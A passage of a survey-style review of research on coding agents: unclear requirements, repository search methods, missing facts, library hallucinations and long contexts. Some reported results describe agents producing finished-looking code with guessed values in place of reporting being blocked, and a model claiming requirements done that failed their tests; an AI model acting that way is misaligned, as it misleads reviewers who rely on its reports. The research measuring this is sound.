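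These models are now old, and the shortened issues were vaguer than most real ones. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a harder test for newer models. They took tasks from SWE-bench Pro and planted three to five gaps in each. The gaps were missing values, contradictions, or vague phrases, such as an instruction to handle part of a version number "appropriately". Only a simulated human had the answers, and it responded only to questions aimed at one of the gaps. Each model had three attempts at each task.

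| Model | Solved with all information given | Solved when it had to ask | Share of gaps it resolved by asking | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks is larger than it would be in ordinary work, partly because a model had to resolve every gap to pass. A model that noticed each of four gaps 36 percent of the time, independently, would notice all four in fewer than 2 percent of tasks. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The share of gaps resolved is a better guide, and by that measure these models missed roughly two thirds or more of the questions they needed to ask.

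The timing of questions also matters. In a companion set of database tasks, most gaps became visible only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of them when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent with just the task description. Models also seem able to learn to ask at the right moment. When the researchers trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

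### Requirements scattered among colleagues

In a company, each person may know only part of a request. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 development assignments in 101 real repositories. Each agent starts with a brief handoff note in a simulated company, where 26 colleagues each know only part of what it needs. It must collect the requirements from them and from workplace records, resolve contradictions, and write the code. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requirements for an assignment are spread over six colleagues on average. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, making the changes much larger than those in SWE-bench.

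The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63 percent of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 and 7 of the 101 assignments. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages, so it obtained less than 2 percent of the requirements they held.

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions about a piece of work to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it never came back to the question in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

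Xuan found that giving models the complete requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for both GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the best of the other models, but did not increase the number of assignments they completed. For GPT-6 Astra, this gain equals a little over two fifths of the tests it had been failing, so the unstated requirements were a large part of the problem. It still failed about a fifth of the tests, which was enough to leave almost every assignment unfinished because the assignments are so big.

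Cornelißen's account of the results for Claude Opus 5.5 agrees with this. Among failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56 percent failed even though the model knew the requirement. The model also reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests. GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, so the results may not hold with real ones, who might volunteer more or answer more slowly.

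Agents do better in some other simulated workplaces. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested them on full days of office work with 15 simulated colleagues, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days. The model is newer and the work is not programming, so the comparison does not show which part of SWE-CoWork is hardest. It does suggest that having to collect information from colleagues does not necessarily stop an agent from finishing.

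### Specifying more, inviting questions or reviewing a plan

The person assigning the work can write a fuller request, invite questions, or ask for a plan and check it before the agent writes any code.

A fuller request avoids relying on the agent to notice what is missing, but it takes a lot of work to write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a SWE-bench Pro request of 6,008 characters beside a realistic chat message of 639. The longer one is a request to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. It includes about 39 names from the code, while the chat message includes none. It also specifies which new functions to write and in which files, so somebody has to design most of the change before writing the request.

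To grade solutions to such short requests fairly, Snorkel AI uses an agent that writes tests to suit each submitted solution, so solutions don't have to use specific function names. The tests can also cover practices that the project follows but the request does not mention. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 24.0 percent. That figure counts only solutions that also meet standards for code quality, so it does not show how much the short requests alone lowered the score.

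Inviting questions takes less effort, and it works well when the agent realises that something is missing. The experiments suggest that the agent should be told explicitly to ask, and should read the code first because it won't see most of the gaps until then. The person also has to be available during the work. Even then, the agent has no reason to ask about something it wrongly believes it knows, such as that cancelled orders should be deleted.

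A plan can expose that kind of assumption. If the agent writes that it will delete the order and send `order_cancelled` to the warehouse, the shop's owner or a programmer can correct both mistakes in a minute, even if they hadn't foreseen either. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) grades an agent's plan separately from its questions and its code, so researchers can study this step. The experiments above did not compare plan review with the other two choices, so the case for it is based mainly on reasoning.

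A request for a small change can reasonably state just the wanted behaviour and any names that outside programs expect, since those are the hardest things to find in the repository. The agent can look up the rest and list its assumptions in a short plan. For a large assignment, the plan should also list every requirement so that someone can check the finished code against it.

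## Finding the code that matters

Even a complete request rarely includes the location of the relevant code. To add cancellations to the invented shop, a model has to find the account page, the refund code that keeps orders in the database, and the part of the warehouse program that recognises `order_void`. The shop has never had cancellations, so probably none of this code contains the word "cancel".

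### Four ways to search a repository

The simplest way to find relevant code is text search. The command `grep` lists every line that contains a given text, and an agent can run it through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Searching the shop for "cancel" finds nothing useful, while searching for "warehouse" leads to the warehouse program and so to the right title. Text search always reads the current files, but whoever runs it has to think of a word that the code uses. Some tools rank whole files instead. BM25, a standard formula for this, scores a file higher the more often it contains words from the request, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for the file's length.

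Similarity search can find code that uses different words from the request. A program first cuts the repository into chunks, and a model trained for the purpose turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers. Chunks with related meanings get similar numbers. When a request arrives, the model converts it in the same way, and the program returns the chunks whose numbers are closest. The search could well connect "cancel" with `order_void`. It could also return a help page about cancelling the newsletter and miss `publish`, a general function that sends all the shop's messages but resembles nothing in the request.

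A dependency graph records how pieces of code are connected rather than what they mean. To build one, a tool goes through each file, notes the functions it defines, and adds a link wherever one function calls another or one file imports another. One step from `order_total` leads to both the checkout page and the invoice page, which is what the model that added the members' discount needed to know. But a graph search needs a starting point, and the graph holds only connections that a tool can read from the code. The shop and the warehouse program share a message title, but neither calls the other's functions, so no link joins them. A graph of calls and imports also would not lead to a settings file that lists the titles the warehouse accepts, or to the accountant's rule about keeping orders, even if somebody had written it into the shop's handbook.

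Coding agents mostly search in several rounds. An agent might search for "warehouse", read the file it finds, notice `order_void`, and search for that. Each result supplies words for the next search, so the agent can reach code that no single search would return. It also has to decide when it has seen enough, with little to guide it. *RepoNav* (2026) points out that shell commands make the agent infer the repository's structure from their output, while tools that return snippets usually give a flat list. When an agent cannot find what it needs, it often tries a patch anyway, fails, and reads similar files again. *ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a major source of wasted tokens.

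### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers score a search by comparing the code it found with the code the change needed. Recall is the share of the needed code that the search found. Precision is the share of the found code that was needed.

Suppose a change needs 100 lines, and an agent reads 200 lines that include 60 of them. Its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its precision is 60/200, or 0.30. An agent that read the whole repository would have perfect recall and almost no precision, so researchers often combine the two in a single score called F1:

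F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It weights them equally, although a missing line may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

### Code that experts marked as necessary

*CONTEXTBENCH*, published in February 2026, contains 1,136 changes from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. To select them, the researchers pooled 4,497 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, removed duplicates, and gave priority to tasks that few agents had solved or whose solutions changed code in many scattered places.

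For each task, a developer marked the needed code by working outwards from the human solution. GPT-5 then made several attempts to write a patch from the marked code alone. If any attempt passed all the tests, the marked code was sufficient, and a second developer removed anything unnecessary. If none did, two more developers marked code for the task, and the three agreed on a final version. A different correct solution could need different code, but in 82 tasks with two correct patches each, the two sets of marked code overlapped by 95 percent.

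The researchers tested four models on 500 of the tasks, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that finds code with basic shell commands. These are the results for individual lines:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Drop from code inspected to code used | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 53.0% |
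| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 40.2% |

(The F1 scores are lower than the formula gives for the averages in the table, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each task before averaging.)

All four models had a line-level F1 below 0.35. They were much better at finding the right files, with an F1 of 0.60 to 0.63. *CONTEXTBENCH* concludes that models favour recall over precision, but at the line level only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 read less, missed more, and resolved fewer tasks.

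The models also failed to use some of the needed code they had already inspected. The drop from needed code inspected to needed code used was between 0.18 and 0.44, and the two models with the largest drops resolved the fewest tasks. Each agent had to declare which code it considered essential before submitting a patch, so incomplete declarations may account for part of the drop. The rest would be a failure to use information the agent had already found, which better search cannot fix.

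The researchers also ran GPT-5 in five different agents:

| Agent | How it finds code | File F1 | Line F1 | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Basic shell commands | 0.63 | 0.31 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | Embeddings, in fixed stages | 0.39 | 0.38 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | Special tools for moving around files | 0.54 | 0.21 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | Special tools for moving around files | 0.46 | 0.13 | 49.0% |
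| Prometheus | A graph of the repository | 0.40 | 0.23 | 51.2% |

The elaborate harnesses were generally no better at finding code than the simple shell agent, and only Agentless beat it at finding the right lines. *CONTEXTBENCH* describes this as a sign of over-engineering. The resolve rates support that interpretation less clearly, since three of the four elaborate agents solved slightly more tasks than the simple one. Prometheus solved 20 more out of 500. OpenHands resolved 49 percent of the tasks despite having the lowest F1 for lines, so reading a lot of unnecessary code cannot have hurt it much.

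### Newer agents

All four of those models date from 2025. In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on 848 issues that at least two strong agents' runs had already solved. They took the lines that successful runs had in common, refined the selection with a language model and checked it by hand. The selection averaged 1,578 lines per issue, more than three times as many as the experts marked in *CONTEXTBENCH*. Each agent had to return the five most relevant regions of code.

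Claude Code, Codex and three other general agents, all running GPT-5.4, found 64 to 68 percent of the right files but only 14 to 19 percent of the right lines. The line figure makes the agents look worse than they are, because they returned fairly short regions, and even a perfect selection of 500 lines would have covered only 58 percent of the target. The successful earlier agents had probably also read some lines they did not need. The figures suggest that agents still find the right file much more reliably than all the right parts of it, but they do not show that search has become worse since 2025.

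Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the selected code affects the repair by having another agent write patches for 150 of the issues, showing it only the regions that one search tool had returned.

| Source of the code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| All the correct regions | 59.7% |
| CoSIL, a model that searches a code graph in several rounds | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 48.0% |
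| A single search with simple embeddings | 23.3% |
| A single search with BM25 | 12.7% |
| Random regions | 4.7% |

CoSIL found 79 percent of the needed lines, far more than any other tool, and the repair agent did about as well with the regions CoSIL found as with the correct ones. The nine-point gap between CoSIL and Codex would probably be smaller in normal work, where the repair agent could look up missing code.

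In a further experiment, the agent received only part of the correct code. On the easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low until the agent had between half and three quarters of the code it needed, and then rose sharply. A correct fix apparently requires several facts at once. Once the agent had three quarters of the needed code, adding irrelevant code made little difference. On the harder issues, better context helped much less.

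The embeddings in that comparison came from a small, simple model, so the results are weak evidence of how well similarity search can work. But even good embedding models do poorly on maintenance requests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CORE-Bench* that these models scored much lower on the searches a coding agent needs than on traditional code search, where a description matches one function. Training the models further on the agent's kind of search improved their scores significantly.

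*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) covers 287 searches based on real work, such as finding the cause of an error or the tests for a change. Codex, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, opened none of the needed files in 27 to 29 percent of cases. A simpler agent with GPT-5.4-mini missed them all in 35 percent. When the agents found a needed file, they typically reached the first one within two or three steps. Some of the misses may be unfair because the benchmark's labels could omit other useful files, and the study did not test whether the agents could have written a correct patch anyway. Neither of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models in SWE-CoWork.

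Agents may also be worse at finding code in private repositories than these figures suggest. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed how the repositories in SWE-bench Verified looked to the agent without changing what the code does. Resolve rates fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The agents also took more steps, and more than 80 percent of the extra steps went to exploring and locating code. Part of the agents' skill at finding code in these projects therefore comes from already being familiar with them.

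### Relevant-looking code without the needed evidence

A search can fill the context window with code about the right subject and still leave out what the model needs to write the change. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this context utility dilution. One example is from cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The task was to write `get_user_config`, a function that chooses among several possible settings.

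The project already had a helper function, `get_config()`, for reading settings and combining them with the defaults, but the request didn't mention it. Similarity search returned the README and other documentation, which shared many words with the request, and missed both the helper and the default settings. Without these in its context, the model wrote code that either read the settings file itself or returned the shared default settings instead of a copy. In the second case, any code that later changed one user's settings could change the defaults for everyone.

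Rivet, the remedy that Pan and colleagues propose, builds the context in three steps:

1. It ranks files by shared words, related meaning and import links, and keeps the top six as starting points.
2. It follows links from those files to the functions they use, the code that calls them, and relevant settings.
3. It packs the results into a fixed number of tokens. If space runs out, it shortens less important functions to their first line or a summary before leaving them out.

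For `get_user_config`, the second step led from the right file to the helper, and the model then used it correctly.

Pan and colleagues tested Rivet on 2,180 Python functions from two benchmarks, with four models and limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Rivet had the highest score in all 16 combinations, beating the next best method by an average of 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Without its second step, its score fell by 17 points on average. A method that received the correct location for the function but only the code around it scored at least 9 points below Rivet, so having the right location was not enough.

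Removing the links to settings lowered the score by 8 points on RepoExec but only half a point on DevEval, where the other links mostly led to the same evidence. This is one of the few direct measurements of how ignoring dependencies that appear only in settings affects a search, and it covers just one model.

The code to change was easier to find in Rivet's tasks than in most maintenance work. Each task involved a single function, which the request often named, and Rivet ranked the right file first in 90 percent of cases on one benchmark and 99 percent on the other. The token limits were also far below what even 2023 models could accept. An agent with a higher limit could include both the README and the helper, but it would still have to find the helper first. The next section discusses whether a fact's position in a long context window matters.

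### Search results that mix old and new code

Embeddings and graphs are built before a search, so they go out of date when an agent edits the code. Suppose an agent renames `order_total` to `checkout_total`, updates the checkout page to use the new name, and then asks a search tool what the page calls. If the tool takes the page's text from the current file but the links from its old graph, it returns code that calls `checkout_total` along with a link to `order_total`. The agent may then try to fix a call to `order_total` that is no longer in the code.

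Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, uses the term mixed-revision context for a search result that combines text from different revisions of a program. Unlike a result that is simply old, a mixed result matches no version of the program, and the new text in it makes the whole result look current.

Shi made 150 test edits to Gin, a web framework, and queried a search tool called Codetrip immediately after each one. When the tool combined current text with older links, two of the 150 edits produced an unsafe result, one mixed and one invalid. Both appeared less than a millisecond after the edit, and correct results followed within 0.8 seconds. Making the tool return results only from one complete version of the program, and wait if that version was not ready, reduced the unsafe results to zero in 150 edits.

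Two other tools returned mixed results in all 30 trials of a renaming test. One updated its graph automatically after a delay, and the other needed a manual update, which Shi ran only after the query. The tests were designed to catch the problem, so they do not show how often it happens in practice. Shi, who developed Codetrip, also did not test whether mixed results lead agents to write worse code. An agent that uses only `grep` and reads files directly avoids this problem because it has no stored graph or embeddings to go out of date.

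### When simple search is enough

The best test of whether an index is worth adding keeps the model the same and changes only the search tools. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks, running each three times. They tested the SuperCoder harness with and without an index that combined embeddings, word search and a graph of function calls. They also tested OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on text search and reading files.

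| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed file among the first five the agent turned to | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Tasks resolved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Cost per resolved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The index clearly helped SuperCoder, but SuperCoder's lead over OpenCode with the index was small enough to be due to chance. Without the index, SuperCoder still had text search but was much worse than OpenCode at finding files, so the index was partly making up for SuperCoder's poor use of simple tools.

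Bhola and colleagues recommend an index mainly for changes that involve several files. When a change needed three or more files, the index raised the share of runs that quickly found one of them from 45 to 91 percent. But the resolve rate for those changes rose by only 6 points, compared with 11 points for changes to a single file. There were too few tasks of each kind to be sure of either figure, but finding one file of a large change is clearly not enough to complete it. Agents can still make the wrong edit after reaching the right function, as a later section explains.

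The best search method also depends on the starting information. In tests of single searches, Qin and Xie found that a map of the repository's structure worked best for tracing an error message to its cause, though plain word searches were competitive. Embeddings did better at finding tests or the other files that a reviewer's comment concerned. Combining one embedding model with the map raised average recall in the first 20 files from 0.71 to 0.73, a small gain for the extra work.

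Better filtering can save money even when it does not improve the patch. Luk and colleagues combined several search methods and trimmed long files and command output before they reached the model. On 50 tasks, these changes halved the number of tokens and cut cost by 36 percent, while the number of resolved tasks differed by only one.

Text search is usually enough when the request or an error message contains a name from the code and the agent can keep searching from there. An index is more useful when the agent cannot guess the project's names, or when it needs to find everything that uses a function it is about to change. Neither reliably finds a rule that appears only in a document. The shop's owner could solve that problem more simply by putting the rule about keeping orders in a comment beside the refund code, where an agent working on cancellations is likely to read it.

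## Supplying the facts an edit depends on

Finding the right code helps an agent only if it has the facts from that code when it writes the edit. Those facts can come from the context window or from parametric memory. Mohammadi and colleagues expressed this idea as a count of missing facts and tested it by giving agents facts and withholding them.

### Counting the missing facts

They call the count coherence debt. For a single edit, the formula is:

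D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts that the edit needs, R is the set of facts in recent context, and K is the set in parametric memory. The expression |C \ (R ∪ K)| is the number of facts the edit needs that are in neither recent context nor parametric memory.

Suppose an agent is adding cancellations to the invented shop. It has read `publish` and the code that saves a customer's new address. The edit needs five facts:

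| Fact | In context | In memory |
|---|---|---|
| `publish` sends the shop's messages | Yes | No |
| How the database library saves a change | Yes | Yes |
| How Python gets today's date | No | Yes |
| The warehouse acts on the title `order_void` | No | No |
| Cancelled orders must stay in the database | No | No |

The agent has two facts in context and two in memory, but one is in both, so it has only three. Two others are missing (D = 2).

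The formula implies that the source of a fact should not matter, so remembering how the database library works is as good as reading about it. It also counts every missing fact equally, though some cause far more damage than others. The total depends on the design of the patch, because another correct solution may need different facts. An agent with a debt of zero can still misuse the facts it has and make an incorrect edit.

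### Migrations with and without the facts

Mohammadi and colleagues invented four libraries (code that other programs reuse) so that models could not know them in advance. For each library, they also invented a migration from version 1 to version 2. Migrating a program that used the Python library, Kestrix, meant replacing `Schema` with `kestrix.Model` and `strict = True` with `mode = 'strict'`, among other changes. A script checked 12 requirements for each migration.

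When models received a description of the migration task but no files or tools, none of the 154 trials met a single requirement. When the prompt also contained the change log and the old source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all of them. The second result is unsurprising, since a model given a list of changes mostly has to apply it. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the two results as a calibration for their other experiments.

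A model can guess some names in code it has never seen if the programmers who wrote the code chose conventional ones. On a fifth invented library, whose new names followed a pattern common in the languages Rust and Elm, models most often met 3 of the 12 requirements by analogy.

The next experiment used a migration with 79 tests in Pydantic, a real and popular Python library for checking data. The researchers again withheld the files. In 32 of 36 trials, the models passed the same 53 tests from memory. The researchers then renamed everything in the library without changing how it worked. In 66 of 70 trials, across seven model families, the models passed the same 24 tests. Those tests covered the ordinary connections between parts of an application, while the failed tests depended on the renamed rules for checking data and reading settings.

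Familiar names therefore accounted for 29 of the 79 tests. A company's private library is like the renamed one, so a model's success with famous libraries is a poor guide to how well it will use private ones.

### What agents write when a fact is missing

Mohammadi and colleagues also removed facts a few at a time. They built small programs with eight independent groups of files. Each group had four tests, and its code depended on one arbitrary number stored in a single place. They removed the number from some groups and hid the tests, which would have revealed it.

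| Groups without their number | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing number made exactly the four tests that depended on it fail. The paper cites this as evidence that the damage from missing facts adds up and does not spread. But the design nearly guaranteed that failures would rise in proportion to the number of missing facts, because the groups were independent and nobody can guess an arbitrary number. In a real program, one missing fact can do much more damage. In SWE-Milestone, a single unknown name could stop every test in a build unit.

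The experiment shows that extra effort cannot replace a missing fact. When half the numbers were missing, five combinations of model and harness each passed 50 to 53 percent of the tests. With all the numbers available, all five passed every test, although their token use differed by as much as a factor of 12.5.

With all eight numbers missing, an agent could not do the task and should have reported that. Whether it did depended heavily on the model:

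| Model and harness | Trials | Reported being blocked | Created the missing file | Carried on without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus in Claude Code | 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable in Claude Code | 8 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Sonnet in Claude Code | 8 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Haiku in Claude Code | 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 in opencode | 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

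Agents reported being blocked in 37 percent of trials. In most of the others, they produced a migration that looked finished but contained wrong values. The agents had been told to make a change, and code with a guessed number is as valid as code with the right one, so nothing forces an agent to stop and a reviewer sees no gap in the result. In the shop, `order_cancelled` looks like a good message title to anyone who has not read the warehouse program.

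Each combination had only six or eight trials, but a separate run of 96 trials with Haiku gave nearly the same rate, 13.5 percent. Results differed among the four models in Claude Code, which shows that the model matters even when the harness stays the same. The zero for GPT-5 could come from the model, Codex or both. A similar pattern appears outside programming. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber asked models to find a statement in a long text that also contained misleading near-matches. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say that they could not find an answer, while GPT models gave confident wrong answers more often than any other family.

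Even Opus may be less dependable in ordinary work than its 100 percent suggests, because a missing file is easy to notice. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only a third of the subtler gaps in HiL-Bench.

### Invented and outdated library calls

Guesses are common in library calls because a model's training data includes so many libraries. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses the term "library hallucination" for code that relies on something a library does not have. The term covers invented libraries, functions and inputs, as well as values of the wrong type.

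The invented names usually make sense. In an example from *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026), a model that lacked the relevant part of a repository wrote `filesystem.isfile(path)`. No such function existed, but there was one called `isdir`, so `isfile` was a reasonable guess. Gu and colleagues describe a model that chose the right known theorem about prime numbers in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but made up a name for it.

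An outdated call is one that used to be correct. Gu and colleagues describe a user of Next.js, a framework for building websites, who asked Claude 3.7 about an error message. The user's version required importing `useRouter` from `next/navigation` instead of the older location, `next/router`. The model tried several repairs without identifying this requirement. A correct repair depended on which version the project used and what that version required. The version may appear only in a settings file, and sometimes a programmer has to infer it from the project's existing calls.

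Supplying the documentation seems the obvious remedy. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works on 270 real changes to popular Python libraries, all made after the 11 models tested had been trained. Each model had to write a short example that used the changed function correctly.

| What the model received | Examples that used the change at all | Share of those examples that ran |
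|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| The description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

The second column covers only the examples that passed the first test, so with full documentation roughly 62 percent of all examples used the change and ran. GPT-4o mini did best, at 72 percent. When Ashik and colleagues also told the models to reason first and check their code against the documentation, the average share that ran rose from 66 to about 74 percent.

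Changes to existing functions caused the most trouble. Even with documentation, only 58 percent of the examples involving these changes ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a function which keeps its name but takes different inputs conflicts more strongly with what the model learned in training.

Mohammadi and colleagues found more direct signs of such a conflict when they changed 5, 10 or 19 of the names in Pydantic and gave the models the new ones. Between the tests with 5 and 19 new names, the share that the models used correctly fell from 30 to 18 percent, and the share for which they mixed the old and new forms rose from 8 to 39 percent.

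Memory of older versions cannot explain all the failures, though, because models also wrote broken examples for brand-new functions. After models received the reasoning and checking instructions, 27 percent of the examples that still failed to run had wrong inputs, and 16 percent assumed behaviour that the function does not have. The documentation was in the context window in all these cases, so most of these mistakes happened because the model failed to use a fact it had been given.

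*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested 11 models that had no training data from after 2023 and could not run their code. A current coding agent would see the error from an invented function and could look up the right one, but it would be less likely to notice an outdated call that still works. The paper therefore scores code twice, once accepting outdated calls that still run and once rejecting them. Retrieving documentation for the right version improved results moderately and produced the smallest gap between the two scores, 3.66 percentage points.

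A stricter remedy combines documentation with checking. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tells the model to use only the imports and usage patterns in the documentation it receives. It then compiles the code, and a separate step compares the result with the documentation and the original task.

### When a document contradicts the code

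A repository can also contain conflicting versions of the same fact. The shop's handbook might still include an instruction to delete cancelled orders, years after the refund code began keeping them. An agent that has read both has a coherence debt of zero for this fact, because the formula does not measure whether the sources agree.

Mohammadi and colleagues created such conflicts by writing a document with ten rules, such as storing money as whole cents, and existing code that broke either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the document wherever the two disagreed. They may have done so because they judged the document's practice to be better, so in some of the trials the document required the worse practice, such as recording times without a time zone, while the code used the better one. The agents followed the document in those trials too.

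A second experiment compared a correct document, an outdated one and no document. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks, and the three conditions together produced 3,385 scorable decisions.

| What the agent had | Better form chosen |
|---|---|
| A document that agreed with good existing code | 100% |
| Only the good existing code | 33% |
| An outdated document that contradicted the good code | 0% |

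An outdated document was therefore worse than none. In the middle row, the agents copied the good practice in the surrounding code only a third of the time. Existing code is evidently a weak way to teach an agent a convention. One correct sentence in a document works much better, but somebody has to update or delete it when it goes out of date.

The agents' total obedience may be partly due to the instructions, because the tasks in the second experiment marked the document as the authority by telling agents to reread it. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the document's authority from the effects of its format and the reading order. An agent that came across an old rule by chance might give it less weight.

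### Long inputs and distance from the edit

Context windows are now large enough that developers can avoid leaving out necessary facts by supplying far more code than the edit needs. Whether this is safe depends on how well models use one fact among a lot of other text, and experiments on that question have produced conflicting results.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that placing a fact far from the request did not make models less likely to use it. They put a needed number in the prompt, followed it with irrelevant text, and then asked for code that used the number. Sonnet, working as an agent, succeeded in every trial with up to 128,000 characters in between. DeepSeek and Qwen models, working without tools, also succeeded in every trial with up to 200,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 tokens. Without the number, the three models succeeded in almost no trials.

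They also gave an agent sixteen rules and then up to 96 unrelated coding tasks, one after another. The agent followed every rule to the end without rereading them, even after about 140,000 tokens. There were only seven trials. The rules also stayed in the context window throughout, so the experiment does not show what happens when a harness shortens a long conversation and drops a rule.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They put the information for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate test, they asked each model to recite the problem, to check that it could still retrieve it. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24 percent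 lower than with short inputs. Accuracy fell even when the filler was blank space.

The loss on programming problems was small for larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on HumanEval fell by 3.1 percentage points and Gemini's by 1.8. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, where nearly every trial with the number succeeded. They note that their results rule out only large effects.

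Hong and colleagues tested 18 models and found that all became less reliable as the input grew, particularly when it contained near-matches to the right answer. Like Mohammadi and colleagues, they saw no notable effect from where the needed fact appeared in the input.

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) kept the length fixed to isolate the effect of similar text. Models had to find one record among 300, in about 20,000 tokens. When the other records were unrelated, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right every time. When the other records had the same format but described different things, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 89 percent and GPT-4.1's to 97 percent. Only Claude Sonnet 4's drop was statistically significant.

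Ghaffari and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input. Each piece of text gets a score for relevance, and the model can go wrong if any competing piece scores high enough to draw attention away from the right one. If N pieces compete independently, each has a probability q of not interfering, and the model would be right a share a of the time by guessing, then:

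accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × q^N

If guessing never works and each competitor has a 0.1 percent chance of interfering, accuracy can be as high as 99 percent with ten competitors but at most 74 percent with 300. N includes only the pieces that compete, so a long novel in the prompt may do less harm than a short list of similar records. Real models are more complicated, and the experiment did not measure attention directly, but the idea fits the results on distance, where the filler did not resemble the needed number.

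Code contains many competitors of this kind. If the shop's warehouse program handles `order_void`, `order_hold` and `order_return` in three nearly identical functions, an agent could well pick the wrong one even if all three are next to the edit.

The studies also differed in what models had to do with the facts. Copying a number into a file is easier than working out how several files interact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the longest input at which a model does a particular job reliably, so a model can have a long effective context for finding one fact and a much shorter one for changing code that depends on several files.

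In tests of actual bug fixing, models also did worse with longer inputs, but the results are hard to interpret. In *LongCodeBench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 29 percent of issues with 32,000 tokens of input and 3 percent with 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 23 percent at 32,000 to 7 percent at a million. Both models are now well out of date.

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave two small models 64,000 tokens that included every file they needed to edit. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7 percent and GPT-5-nano none. Working as an agent, GPT-5-nano resolved 31 percent of a sample of 100 tasks, mostly with less than 30,000 tokens of context. Raju and colleagues attribute the failures to the long input. But they did not test single attempts with short inputs, and many patches failed because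 they used wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist. An agent can notice and correct such mistakes, so the difference may have as much to do with the number of attempts as with the length of the input.

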